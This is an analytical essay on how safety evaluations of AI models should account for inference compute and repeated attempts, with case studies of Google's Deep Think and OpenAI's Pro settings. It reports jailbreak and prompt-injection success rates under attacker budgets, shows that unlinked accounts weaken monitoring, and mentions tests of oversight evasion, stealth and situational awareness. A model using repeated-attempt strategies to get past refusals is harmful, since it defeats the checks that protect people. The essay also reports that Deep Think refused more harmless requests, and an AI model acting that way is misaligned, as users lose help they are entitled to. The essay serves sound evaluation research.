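Longer reasoning can also change how a model behaves. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that models often resisted attacks better when given more reasoning compute, though not in every area tested. In its August 2026 system card for an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning effort, which most users get, and capability at the highest. The safety figures are a cautious estimate for higher settings only in areas where extra reasoning makes the model safer.

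### Failure rates differ between prompts

The 2% example assumes that every harmful request is equally likely to get a harmful answer, but in real models the likelihood varies between requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so more than four-fifths of the requests got no harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

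The safety ranking of two models can also depend on the number of samples. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when they drew few samples, but to more after about 1,000 samples.

A beta distribution, Beta(α, β), conveniently describes failure rates that vary from prompt to prompt, with a mean of α / (α + β). For Beta(1, 99), the mean is 1%, and the chance that a randomly chosen prompt produces no failure in k attempts is 99 / (99 + k). The chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 100/199, or about 50%. If every prompt had the same 1% rate, that chance would be 63%. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean of 1%, but concentrates the risk in far fewer prompts.

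| Attempts | Every prompt at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |

The three cases are fairly close at eight attempts, roughly the scale of the parallel products in these examples, but very far apart at a thousand, which a persistent user could reach with a short script. All three have the same average failure rate, so an evaluator who reports only the average doesn't give readers enough information to predict the effect of persistence.

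Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show this slower growth. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The attackers adapted as they went, which should have made later attempts more successful, so the shortfall probably means that some targets were much harder to break than others.

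### Predicting many attempts from few

Running every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so evaluators want to extrapolate from a small number of samples. Researchers typically estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of samples they have, plot log pass@k against log k, and extend a straight line to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this method is statistically unsound.

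Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy. The pass@k estimates are not independent, because they all come from the same samples. For a single problem with some successes and some failures, any one estimate determines all the others. The noise also varies greatly with k. With 100 samples of a problem whose true success rate is 1%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100, but the regression weights them equally. Even with perfect data, a power law may hold only at large k, or not at all, so a line that fits the first hundred attempts can have the wrong slope for the next thousand. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

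Kazdan and colleagues instead model the raw counts. They assume that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution and that each problem's number of successes follows a binomial distribution with that problem's rate. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. A problem with no successes in 20 tries counts as evidence of a low rate, without forcing the estimate to zero.

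They also change how samples are allocated across problems. Performance at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, since easy ones will succeed anyway. Their dynamic sampling always tries the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they derive an ideal number of samples per problem proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)). This peaks at p = 1/(2k), so someone predicting performance at 1,000 attempts should concentrate on problems that succeed about once in 2,000 tries. In a refusal test, where "success" means an unsafe answer, these are prompts for which a short test would record no unsafe answers.

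In a simulation with 64 problems and a total of 256 samples, a new estimator predicted pass@1,000 with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.4 percentage points when the samples were spread evenly and 0.2 with dynamic sampling. An older method, which fits a distribution, had errors of about 17 and 5 points. The simulation was fairly easy because it spread success rates evenly from 0 to 1, so nearly every problem would be solved within 1,000 attempts. On real data from mathematics, programming and harmful requests, the new estimator's squared error was more than ten times lower than its rivals' for some models. Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate dynamic sampling's contribution to those results.

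For safety, prompts that never fail are the hardest to predict. A fitted beta distribution gives every prompt a failure rate above zero, so it predicts that all of them will eventually fail. If half the prompts are impossible to break, the share that fails levels off at 50%, and Kazdan and colleagues show that sampling every prompt equally then produces predictions that are too high. Their data stop at 10,000 attempts per problem, so they cannot check failure rates much below 1 in 10,000, although large developers care about much rarer failures. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover users who learn from earlier refusals.

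Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply a similar model to 159 harmful requests. Their best estimator starts from A(n), the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer after n attempts, and extends it to a larger number N:

A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

If refusal has failed for 40% of requests after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3, the predicted failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 10^−0.3, or about 70%. Feng and colleagues predicted failure rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They found that an attack's success rate on one attempt is a poor guide to its success rate over many. One attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the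 fifteenth.

Angell and colleagues use a different shortcut, which requires access to the model's weights. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This method estimates the probability for each prompt directly, so it doesn't depend on a beta distribution fitting the whole set of prompts.

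### What a hundred samples per prompt showed

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a short safety test with a longer one on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The four models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, all old or small by current standards. The short test drew three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the least random setting. The long test drew 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer.

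On the short test, where 1 is perfect, Gemma and GPT-OSS looked nearly identical, scoring 0.978 and 0.989. Across 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. These failure rates differ by a factor of 2.5, though that factor depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

| Counted as failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
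| Also answers that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is a reliability problem but gives little help to someone with harmful aims. The first row is more relevant to a developer worried about misuse.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides failures, but the number of samples alone cannot explain the gap between the two tests, because more samples make an average more precise without systematically shifting it. The study scores a safe answer as 1, one that fails to refuse clearly as 0.5, and harmful or incoherent text as 0. On this scale, Gemma scores about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92 in the long test, well below their scores in the short one. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the short test had 270 answers per model, so something else probably differed between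 the two runs.

As the number of samples increased, the share of prompts with no failures fell for all four models, as it would for any model with failure rates above zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which uses a similar phased design, also reports that its failure estimates stabilized only after a moderate number of samples. Broadwater puts that number at 20 to 50 per prompt and estimates that going from 3 samples to 50 on 225 prompts would raise the cost from $0.06 to $0.95 per model.

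The number of samples needed depends on the question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that responses to the same prompt could flip between refusal and compliance, with an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions. Ten samples are reasonable for learning what a model usually does with a prompt, but far too few for finding rare failures. After ten safe answers in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true failure rate is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 safe answers in a row, assuming independent samples. Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated, for instance because of how the provider serves the model, which would make these limits too optimistic.

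### Defender success by attacker budget

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "worst-case defender success rate" for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The rate depends on the number of attempts, n, because the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. If attempts on a given request were independent and each had failure rate p, the success rate would be the average of (1 − p)^n over the requests. OpenAI's attackers adapt to earlier answers, so OpenAI has to measure the rate at each value of n.

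The same card reports the security company Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads to try to redirect it. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports results per query on a separate, internal set of indirect injections, where the share of queries on which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. If every query had the same independent failure rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would resist all of 100 attempts only 2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra would do so 81% of the time.

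A budget-based measure is more sensitive to grader errors, because one false alarm among n answers counts as a failure. A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers would report at least one failure in 39% of 100-attempt series, even for a model that never failed. In the August GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it expects more variable results at high attacker budgets, because both the model and the grader must perform reliably across all the attempts. It also calls the results directional, and it ran the test without the classifiers (separate models that screen for harmful content) that protect the product.

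*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the grader can affect results. In its main benchmark, Llama 2 produced no unsafe answers to 50 unmodified harmful requests, whether the grader searched for refusal phrases or was a language model applying a written rubric. With 100 answers per request, the phrase search flagged at least one answer as unsafe for every request, while the rubric grader did so for half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or off-topic, and the phrase search counted anything without a refusal phrase as unsafe. The same problem could affect the 10,000-sample results of Angell and colleagues, which relied on an automated judge. Having people check the flagged answers would remove many false alarms with modest effort, since a well-behaved model should produce few answers that get flagged.

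### Whether to project results to larger budgets

Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that safety evaluations should estimate risk at budgets larger than the ones they test, because an attacker will keep spending as long as the expected payoff exceeds the cost. A safety claim would then state the budget and deployment conditions it covers. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort by total computation instead of the number of attempts, since attempts can differ enormously in how much computation they use. Within a single model, the computation needed to get a harmful answer varied by up to about a factor of five between categories of harm.

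The main objection to judging risk by the model's refusal failure curve alone is that refusals are only one of several safeguards, and some of the others also see repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption as layers of one defence. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more broadly for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and uses a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations.

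Monitoring can greatly reduce the chance that repeated attempts get past a model's refusals. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account blocked. A user who keeps trying then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being blocked. With ten accounts that the developer fails to link, the chance rises to 84%, and without monitoring it approaches 100% as attempts increase. Monitoring therefore helps a lot where accounts are hard to replace, less where they are easy to replace, and not at all for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

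Account monitoring is also less useful when the product itself draws the samples, because a user who sends one request to an eight-sample setting has made only one visible attempt. An output filter that catches 90% of unsafe final answers would still cut the rate under the worst selector from 15% to 1.5%. But it would also cut the standard setting's rate from 2% to 0.2%, so the higher-compute setting would remain 7.5 times as likely to return an unsafe answer.

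## Google's treatment of Gemini Deep Think

Deep Think is Google's name for a higher-compute setting of its Gemini models. Google released the first version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in August 2025 with a full safety assessment and its own model card. In February 2026, it released a much stronger version without a model card. An assessment appeared a week later in the model card for another product.

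### What Google added to Gemini 2.5 Pro

The first Deep Think looked like a setting because users of the Gemini app turned it on with a button after choosing Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Google had done extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), which had probably changed the weights. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), this training used multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and Google also provided a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. The card doesn't say how many hypotheses the system tests at once or how it chooses among them.

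Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro, and 87.6% on a competitive programming test, compared with 74.2%. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it scored 60.7% and 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. The olympiad comparison is the most informative because 2.5 Pro's score is a best-of-32 result, while Deep Think's is pass@1. Selecting from 32 samples of 2.5 Pro therefore gave only about half of Deep Think's score. The rest of the gain presumably came from the extra training, longer reasoning or a better way of combining samples.

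A slower variant, which took hours per problem, had reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad. Google gave that variant to a small group of mathematicians and academics, and sold a faster one that reached bronze level to subscribers to its Google AI Ultra plan. The card has no results for the slower variant. Google ran its dangerous-capability tests on a preliminary implementation of the faster one, with a slightly different thinking prompt and a serving set-up that it later changed to handle longer outputs better. Google did not think these differences affected its conclusions. That is plausible for changes this small, but it would be much less plausible for a variant that runs for hours.

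### Why the first Deep Think got its own assessment

Google's internal rules for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, set capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before Google's next assessment. Google regularly tests its most powerful models, and also tests any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It put 2.5 Deep Think in the second group, citing "exceptional differences" from earlier 2.5 Pro models.

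Google did not define "exceptional" with a number or say whether the differences had to come from training or from extra computation. In this case it looked at what the whole system could do, which is the right basis for judging misuse because an attacker can use an ability regardless of its source.

| Domain | Result for 2.5 Deep Think | Change from 2.5 Pro | Google's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
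| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Useful help with some stages of some attacks | Higher scores on every multiple-choice test; more detailed answers | Alert threshold reached; critical level undecided |
| Cybersecurity | 3 of 13 hard hacking challenges in one suite, 4 of 12 in another | Some improvement | Alert threshold reached, as with 2.5 Pro; critical level not reached |
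| AI research and development | 0.96 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human-written solution | Broadly similar | Below alert threshold |
| Deceptive alignment (ability to evade oversight) | 3 of 11 situational-awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Some improvement | Critical levels not reached |

Deep Think was far better than 2.5 Pro at mathematics but hardly better at machine-learning research. Large gains on general benchmarks were therefore a reasonable trigger for further tests, but they did not reliably show which dangers had grown.

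Google's scoring method also affected how much of Deep Think's advantage the tests could show. In cybersecurity, a challenge counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, and Deep Think had 50 attempts at each hard challenge in the second suite. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would solve such a challenge 92% of the time, so repeated attempts already capture most of what parallel sampling could add. A user who submits one request might see a larger difference between 2.5 Pro and Deep Think than the table suggests. For the multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests, Google instead averaged 100 runs, which does show the improvement in a single answer.

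### What the CBRN warning meant

The critical level, CBRN Uplift Level 1, applied to models that could significantly help an actor with few resources cause a mass-casualty event. Google found that Deep Think had enough knowledge of some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, but Google needed further study to determine whether it had reached the critical level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that Deep Think had crossed "a critical threshold in some risk areas", but Google had established only that it had reached the alert threshold.

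The finding rested mainly on Deep Think's general capabilities and on the judgement of 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, who worked through specific attack scenarios. They estimated that Deep Think gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Outside testing groups found that its answers were more specific than before and sometimes actionable, but also contained inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice. An attacker with few resources is unlikely to notice these errors, so a selector that removed them could help that attacker a great deal.

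Google added measures to block dangerous answers from Deep Think and set rate limits. An automated system flagged possible misuse for human reviewers, who included CBRN specialists and could have accounts disabled. Red teams tried to break these protections, and an internal council reviewed the safety case before launch. Google argued that building a CBRN weapon would take many interactions, which would give monitoring many chances to catch an attempt. It ran the capability tests without the safeguards, so the results show what Deep Think could do if the safeguards failed.

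Later analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google could not have known this in August, so its safeguards were a precaution. 2.5 Pro's results would not have prompted them, because Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach this alert threshold. This is the clearest case in Google's record in which using one model's results as a proxy for another's would have misled the company.

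Comparisons with later verdicts are harder because Google revised its framework between August, when it assessed 2.5 Deep Think, and November, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The framework had looked mainly at capability, and the revision judged expected real-world harm more directly. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than 2.5 Deep Think on questions about planning gene-cloning experiments and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols, yet Google placed it below the CBRN alert threshold. The new standard may well be better, but that placement does not imply that Gemini 3 Pro is less capable than 2.5 Deep Think.

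### More refusals of harmless requests

In Google's automated tests, Deep Think's text answers scored 16.3 percentage points better than 2.5 Pro's on content safety, and the tone of its refusals improved by the same amount. Its answers about images scored 2.1 points worse, though the failures were not egregious. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe fell by 9.9 points, which Google linked to refusals of harmless requests.

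Some of the safety gain may come from caution, since a model that refuses more of everything will break fewer content rules. The figures can't separate the effect of parallel thinking from that of the extra training. They do show that refusal results for 2.5 Pro would have described Deep Think poorly, overstating both its harmful output and its willingness to answer ordinary requests.

### How much the February 2026 upgrade added

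Google introduced Gemini 3 Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. According to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, safety testers got access before Ultra subscribers did. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported that a major upgrade in February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, reached a rating of 3,455 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, and performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 mathematical olympiad. About six months earlier, Google had limited this olympiad ability to a small group of academics, but now any Ultra subscriber could use it.

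The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* compares these scores with those of Gemini 3 Pro. This is the mismatched comparison described earlier, because the upgraded mode ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week after the upgrade. (*Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes Deep Think as the foundation for 3.1 Pro, but Google DeepMind's product page describes 3.1 Pro as the foundation for Deep Think.) Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives scores for 3.1 Pro in its standard setting, which make it possible to separate the newer model's contribution to the gain from Deep Think's.

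| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,512 | not reported | 3,455 |

Of the 53.5-point gain on ARC-AGI-2, 46 points came with the new underlying model and only 7.5 with Deep Think, though those 7.5 points raised the score from 77.1% to 84.6% and removed a third of the remaining errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the new model added 6.9 points and Deep Think added 4.0, down from the 13.2 points Deep Think added in the 2.5 generation. The second Deep Think clearly qualified for a separate assessment if the test is how far a mode exceeds anything the public could use the day before, but it was less exceptional than the first if the test is how far a mode exceeds its own underlying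 model.

### What Google published afterwards

The February announcement mentions no safety tests and no model card. Google never added a card for this version to its public list, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which still had a separate entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in late November 2026. Google had called the first Deep Think "an enhanced reasoning model", but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think mode as "an optional setting". This change may explain the missing card, since a policy of one card per model would not give a setting its own card.

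Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, dated February 19, 2026, later reported a full evaluation of 3.1 Pro "focusing on Deep Think mode". The card doesn't mention the delay or give the dates of the tests, so Google may have finished them before it released the upgrade. Testing the higher-compute setting and applying the result to both settings makes sense, because a system that stays below a threshold with more computation should also stay below it with less.

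With Deep Think on, the model stayed below the alert thresholds for CBRN, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment, though it had improved a lot in some areas. It averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. It also almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently.

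Cybersecurity was the exception to the rule that more computation means more capability. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google tested 3.1 Pro both with and without Deep Think. Adjusted for inference costs, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think, and Google saw no sign of higher capability even with large amounts of computation. Google does not explain why, but one likely reason is that hacking is a long sequence of actions in which the agent learns from each result, so it may be better to use computation for more steps than for more thought before each step. AISI's finding that hacking scores keep rising up to 50 million tokens is compatible with this, since its agents used those tokens to work through the task.

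This result also shows that evaluators can't assume the most expensive setting is the most dangerous. Google would have underestimated the model's cybersecurity capabilities if it had tested them only with Deep Think on and at a fixed cost.

Cybersecurity is the only domain in the February card with results for both settings, so elsewhere the published comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro mix the effect of Deep Think with that of a newer model. The card also has no content-safety or refusal figures for Deep Think. On those measures it compares 3.1 Pro with 3 Pro, and the changes are at most 0.33 points. The previous Deep Think had changed some of these measures by 10 to 16 points, so there is little reason to assume that the new one matched its underlying model.

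### Deep Think in the Gemini 4 family

Google has published much more about the safety of its next generation, but not about Deep Think as a separate setting. The late November list of cards had only one Gemini 4 entry, for Gemini 4 Argon. It had none for a Gemini 4 Deep Think or for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on November 10 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The list does not show whether Google plans a Deep Think mode for these models.

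Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation in general and for cybersecurity and manipulation, but its misuse assessments have no heading for Deep Think. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes in the 217-page report that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the first critical levels for cybersecurity and biological risks. Google has added safeguards in response. A later Deep Think mode built on Argon would need at least the same safeguards, whether or not anyone tested it separately. A separate test would still matter for refusals and any higher thresholds.

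Google has moved some of the extra computation into the standard setting. It raised Argon's output limit from 64,000 tokens to 1 million so that the model can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens in "a single trajectory", according to the company's chief AI architect, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could produce 192,000. A test of Argon in its standard setting can therefore involve more reasoning than a test of the first Deep Think did, if the evaluators let the model use its full limit.

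### Whether outsiders could build the same thing

The February release is open to criticism because Google had judged the previous Deep Think exceptional enough for a full assessment, and that assessment had turned up a warning that tests of the standard model had not. Google then sold a stronger version, and for a week nobody outside the company could tell whether a similar assessment existed. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had earlier accused Google of breaching commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

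Outsiders could not easily have filled this gap in testing. For *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI had to run the whole FrontierMath benchmark on the first version by hand through the app, because there was no way to send it questions automatically. Running thousands of refusal tests that way is not feasible.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had focused on the wrong problem. Brown argued that outsiders could probably reproduce a scaffold like Deep Think (the software that runs the samples and combines them) around the ordinary model, and that the deeper problem was evaluating models without regard to inference budget. Brown criticized the whole field for this in the ICML talk described earlier, so the criticism applies to OpenAI as much as to Google.

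How easily outsiders could reproduce Deep Think depends on the version and the task. The upgraded mode beat 3.1 Pro by 7.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 4.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, and a competent outsider with access to 3.1 Pro could plausibly have matched much of that gain. The first Deep Think looks harder to copy because best-of-32 sampling from 2.5 Pro reached only half of Deep Think's olympiad score, although a more elaborate scaffold might have done better. Outsiders also can't repeat Google's extra training, and without a way to check answers, they would struggle to pick the best one as well as Deep Think does on tasks such as the laboratory work behind the CBRN warning.

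If Brown is right that anyone can build the scaffold, releasing Deep Think adds little risk, because the ordinary model already posed that risk. But then the tests of the ordinary model were too weak. Say a developer would add safeguards if a model could complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model has a 30% chance on each in the standard setting. An outsider who draws eight independent samples per task, and picks a correct one 70% of the time when at least one is correct, would complete about 66%. The developer would have released the model without the safeguards that its own rules require. So the easier a scaffold is to reproduce, the stronger the case for testing the underlying model with a high inference budget before its release, instead of running a special test when the mode comes out.

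If outsiders can't reproduce the scaffold, the mode offers something that nobody could get from the ordinary model, so the developer has to run a high-budget test on the mode itself before releasing it. If outsiders can reproduce it, the high-budget test should come before the ordinary model's release.

Brown's first point was largely irrelevant in February 2026 because of the order of the releases. For a week, Deep Think was the only public product that ran on the new underlying model. Outsiders could build scaffolds only around Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its standard setting, so reproducing a system that scored 84.6% would have been much harder. On either view, an assessment was due with that release because it was the first time the public could use the new model.

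Brown's second point is stronger, because a separate card for Deep Think would still have described only one budget, chosen by Google. The cybersecurity test in the 3.1 Pro card comes closer to what Brown asks for, since Google compared the two settings and took cost into account. But Google published only its conclusion, without the scores or budgets, so an outsider can't tell how much computation "high levels of inference" involved or whether an attacker could afford more.

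## OpenAI's Pro settings from o1 pro to GPT-5.4 Pro

Pro is OpenAI's name for a higher-compute setting of its reasoning models. Between December 2024 and March 2026, the company sold at least six Pro settings: o1 pro, o3-pro, and Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI generally relied on the underlying model's card to cover Pro, whereas Google gave the first Deep Think its own model card. How well OpenAI's cards described Pro varied by release.

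### The o1 card and the released o1

OpenAI released o1 and o1 pro in December 2024 with a system card for o1. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the o1 in the card often scored below its predecessor, o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its preparedness tests, which measure dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during development) that was worse at following instructions. Mowshowitz complained that the card therefore described neither the o1 on sale nor o1 pro. He asked OpenAI which results applied to which system and had no substantive reply after two days.

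The card was only indirect evidence about o1 pro, because o1 pro's weights and amount of computation both differed from what OpenAI had tested. The difference in weights is the more basic problem, and according to OpenAI, the o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro releases did not repeat it. Roon also said that preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But a weaker checkpoint is a poor choice for that purpose, because it can stay below a threshold that the released model exceeds.

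OpenAI's card described its results as a lower bound on what o1 could do. Mowshowitz replied that a claim of safety needs an upper bound. The two bounds can be far apart. METR, which also evaluated o1, judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. If a model fails 60% of its tasks and 70% of those failures are fixable, its success rate could rise from 40% to 82% without any change to the weights.

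### o3-pro and the missing card

OpenAI launched o3-pro on June 10, 2025, for its more expensive ChatGPT plans and for developers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, expert reviewers preferred it to o3 in every category tested, and it consistently scored higher on academic tests. OpenAI addressed safety in one sentence of the announcement, stating that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referring readers to the o3 card. In that card, OpenAI had concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, calls for stronger safeguards before release when a model reaches High.

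The launch material also used what OpenAI calls "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four attempts. This is much stricter than pass@4, which needs one success in four. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time on every question scores 66%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 81%. Reliability also matters for misuse, since a novice can't pick out the one good laboratory protocol in a set.

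Outside measurements of o3-pro were less impressive. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page gives it 147 on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with the OpenAI model of April 16, 2025, presumably o3. *o3 turns pro* (2025), Mowshowitz's post on the launch, collected other early results. On a word-connection puzzle, o3-pro scored 87.3% to o3's 79.5%. It was barely better than o3 on a benchmark of made-up facts, and it scored no better overall on the benchmark collection LiveBench, mainly because it did far worse at agentic coding. So the o3 card was probably a reasonable guide to what o3-pro could do, though OpenAI had published nothing to let readers check this for dangerous capabilities.

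Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected on principle to o3-pro's missing system card. Brundage wrote that the term "system card" is used because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". Brundage suspected that o3-pro belonged at the same Preparedness level as o3 and wasn't very worried about this release, but thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the scores were similar and other launches were coming, it should have said so. Brundage was concerned about later launches, for which the same loose process would be more dangerous.

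Mowshowitz agreed, and suggested two explanations OpenAI could have given instead of publishing a new card: that the o3 tests already covered high inference costs, or that its staff had tested o3-pro and found no important difference. Mowshowitz guessed that something like the second had happened. A third possible reason, that a product sold only on the $200-a-month plan doesn't count as a release, would have fitted OpenAI's past decisions, but Mowshowitz did not accept it. Whatever the reason, Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's scores on the same charts as o3's. OpenAI could have given either of the first two explanations in a sentence. Instead, it published a sentence about the shared underlying model, which is a reason the results might carry over, but didn't say whether anyone had checked.

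### The GPT-5 card and its biology exception

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, or GPT-5 Pro, as the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking run with parallel test-time compute. For that reason, OpenAI considered the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun the safety evaluations on it.

Biology was an exception. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in the biological and chemical domain, with or without parallel compute, meaning that it might meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and called the decision precautionary. It also ran its biological evaluations on Pro, reasoning that parallel compute can raise some scores and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the threshold.

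OpenAI plotted the scores in charts, but its written commentary gives no figures for Pro and doesn't compare it with the standard setting. Several remarks about the whole group of models do imply a limit on how much Pro can have added.

| Biological test | Expert baseline | OpenAI's comment on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | None given | A version of gpt-5-thinking trained not to refuse seemed able to combine information across all five stages |
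| Virology troubleshooting with images (350 questions) | 22.1% (median expert) | All models above the baseline |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All models below both; ChatGPT agent highest |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All models above the first and none above the second; o3 highest |
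| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | gpt-5-thinking highest, one point above o3 |

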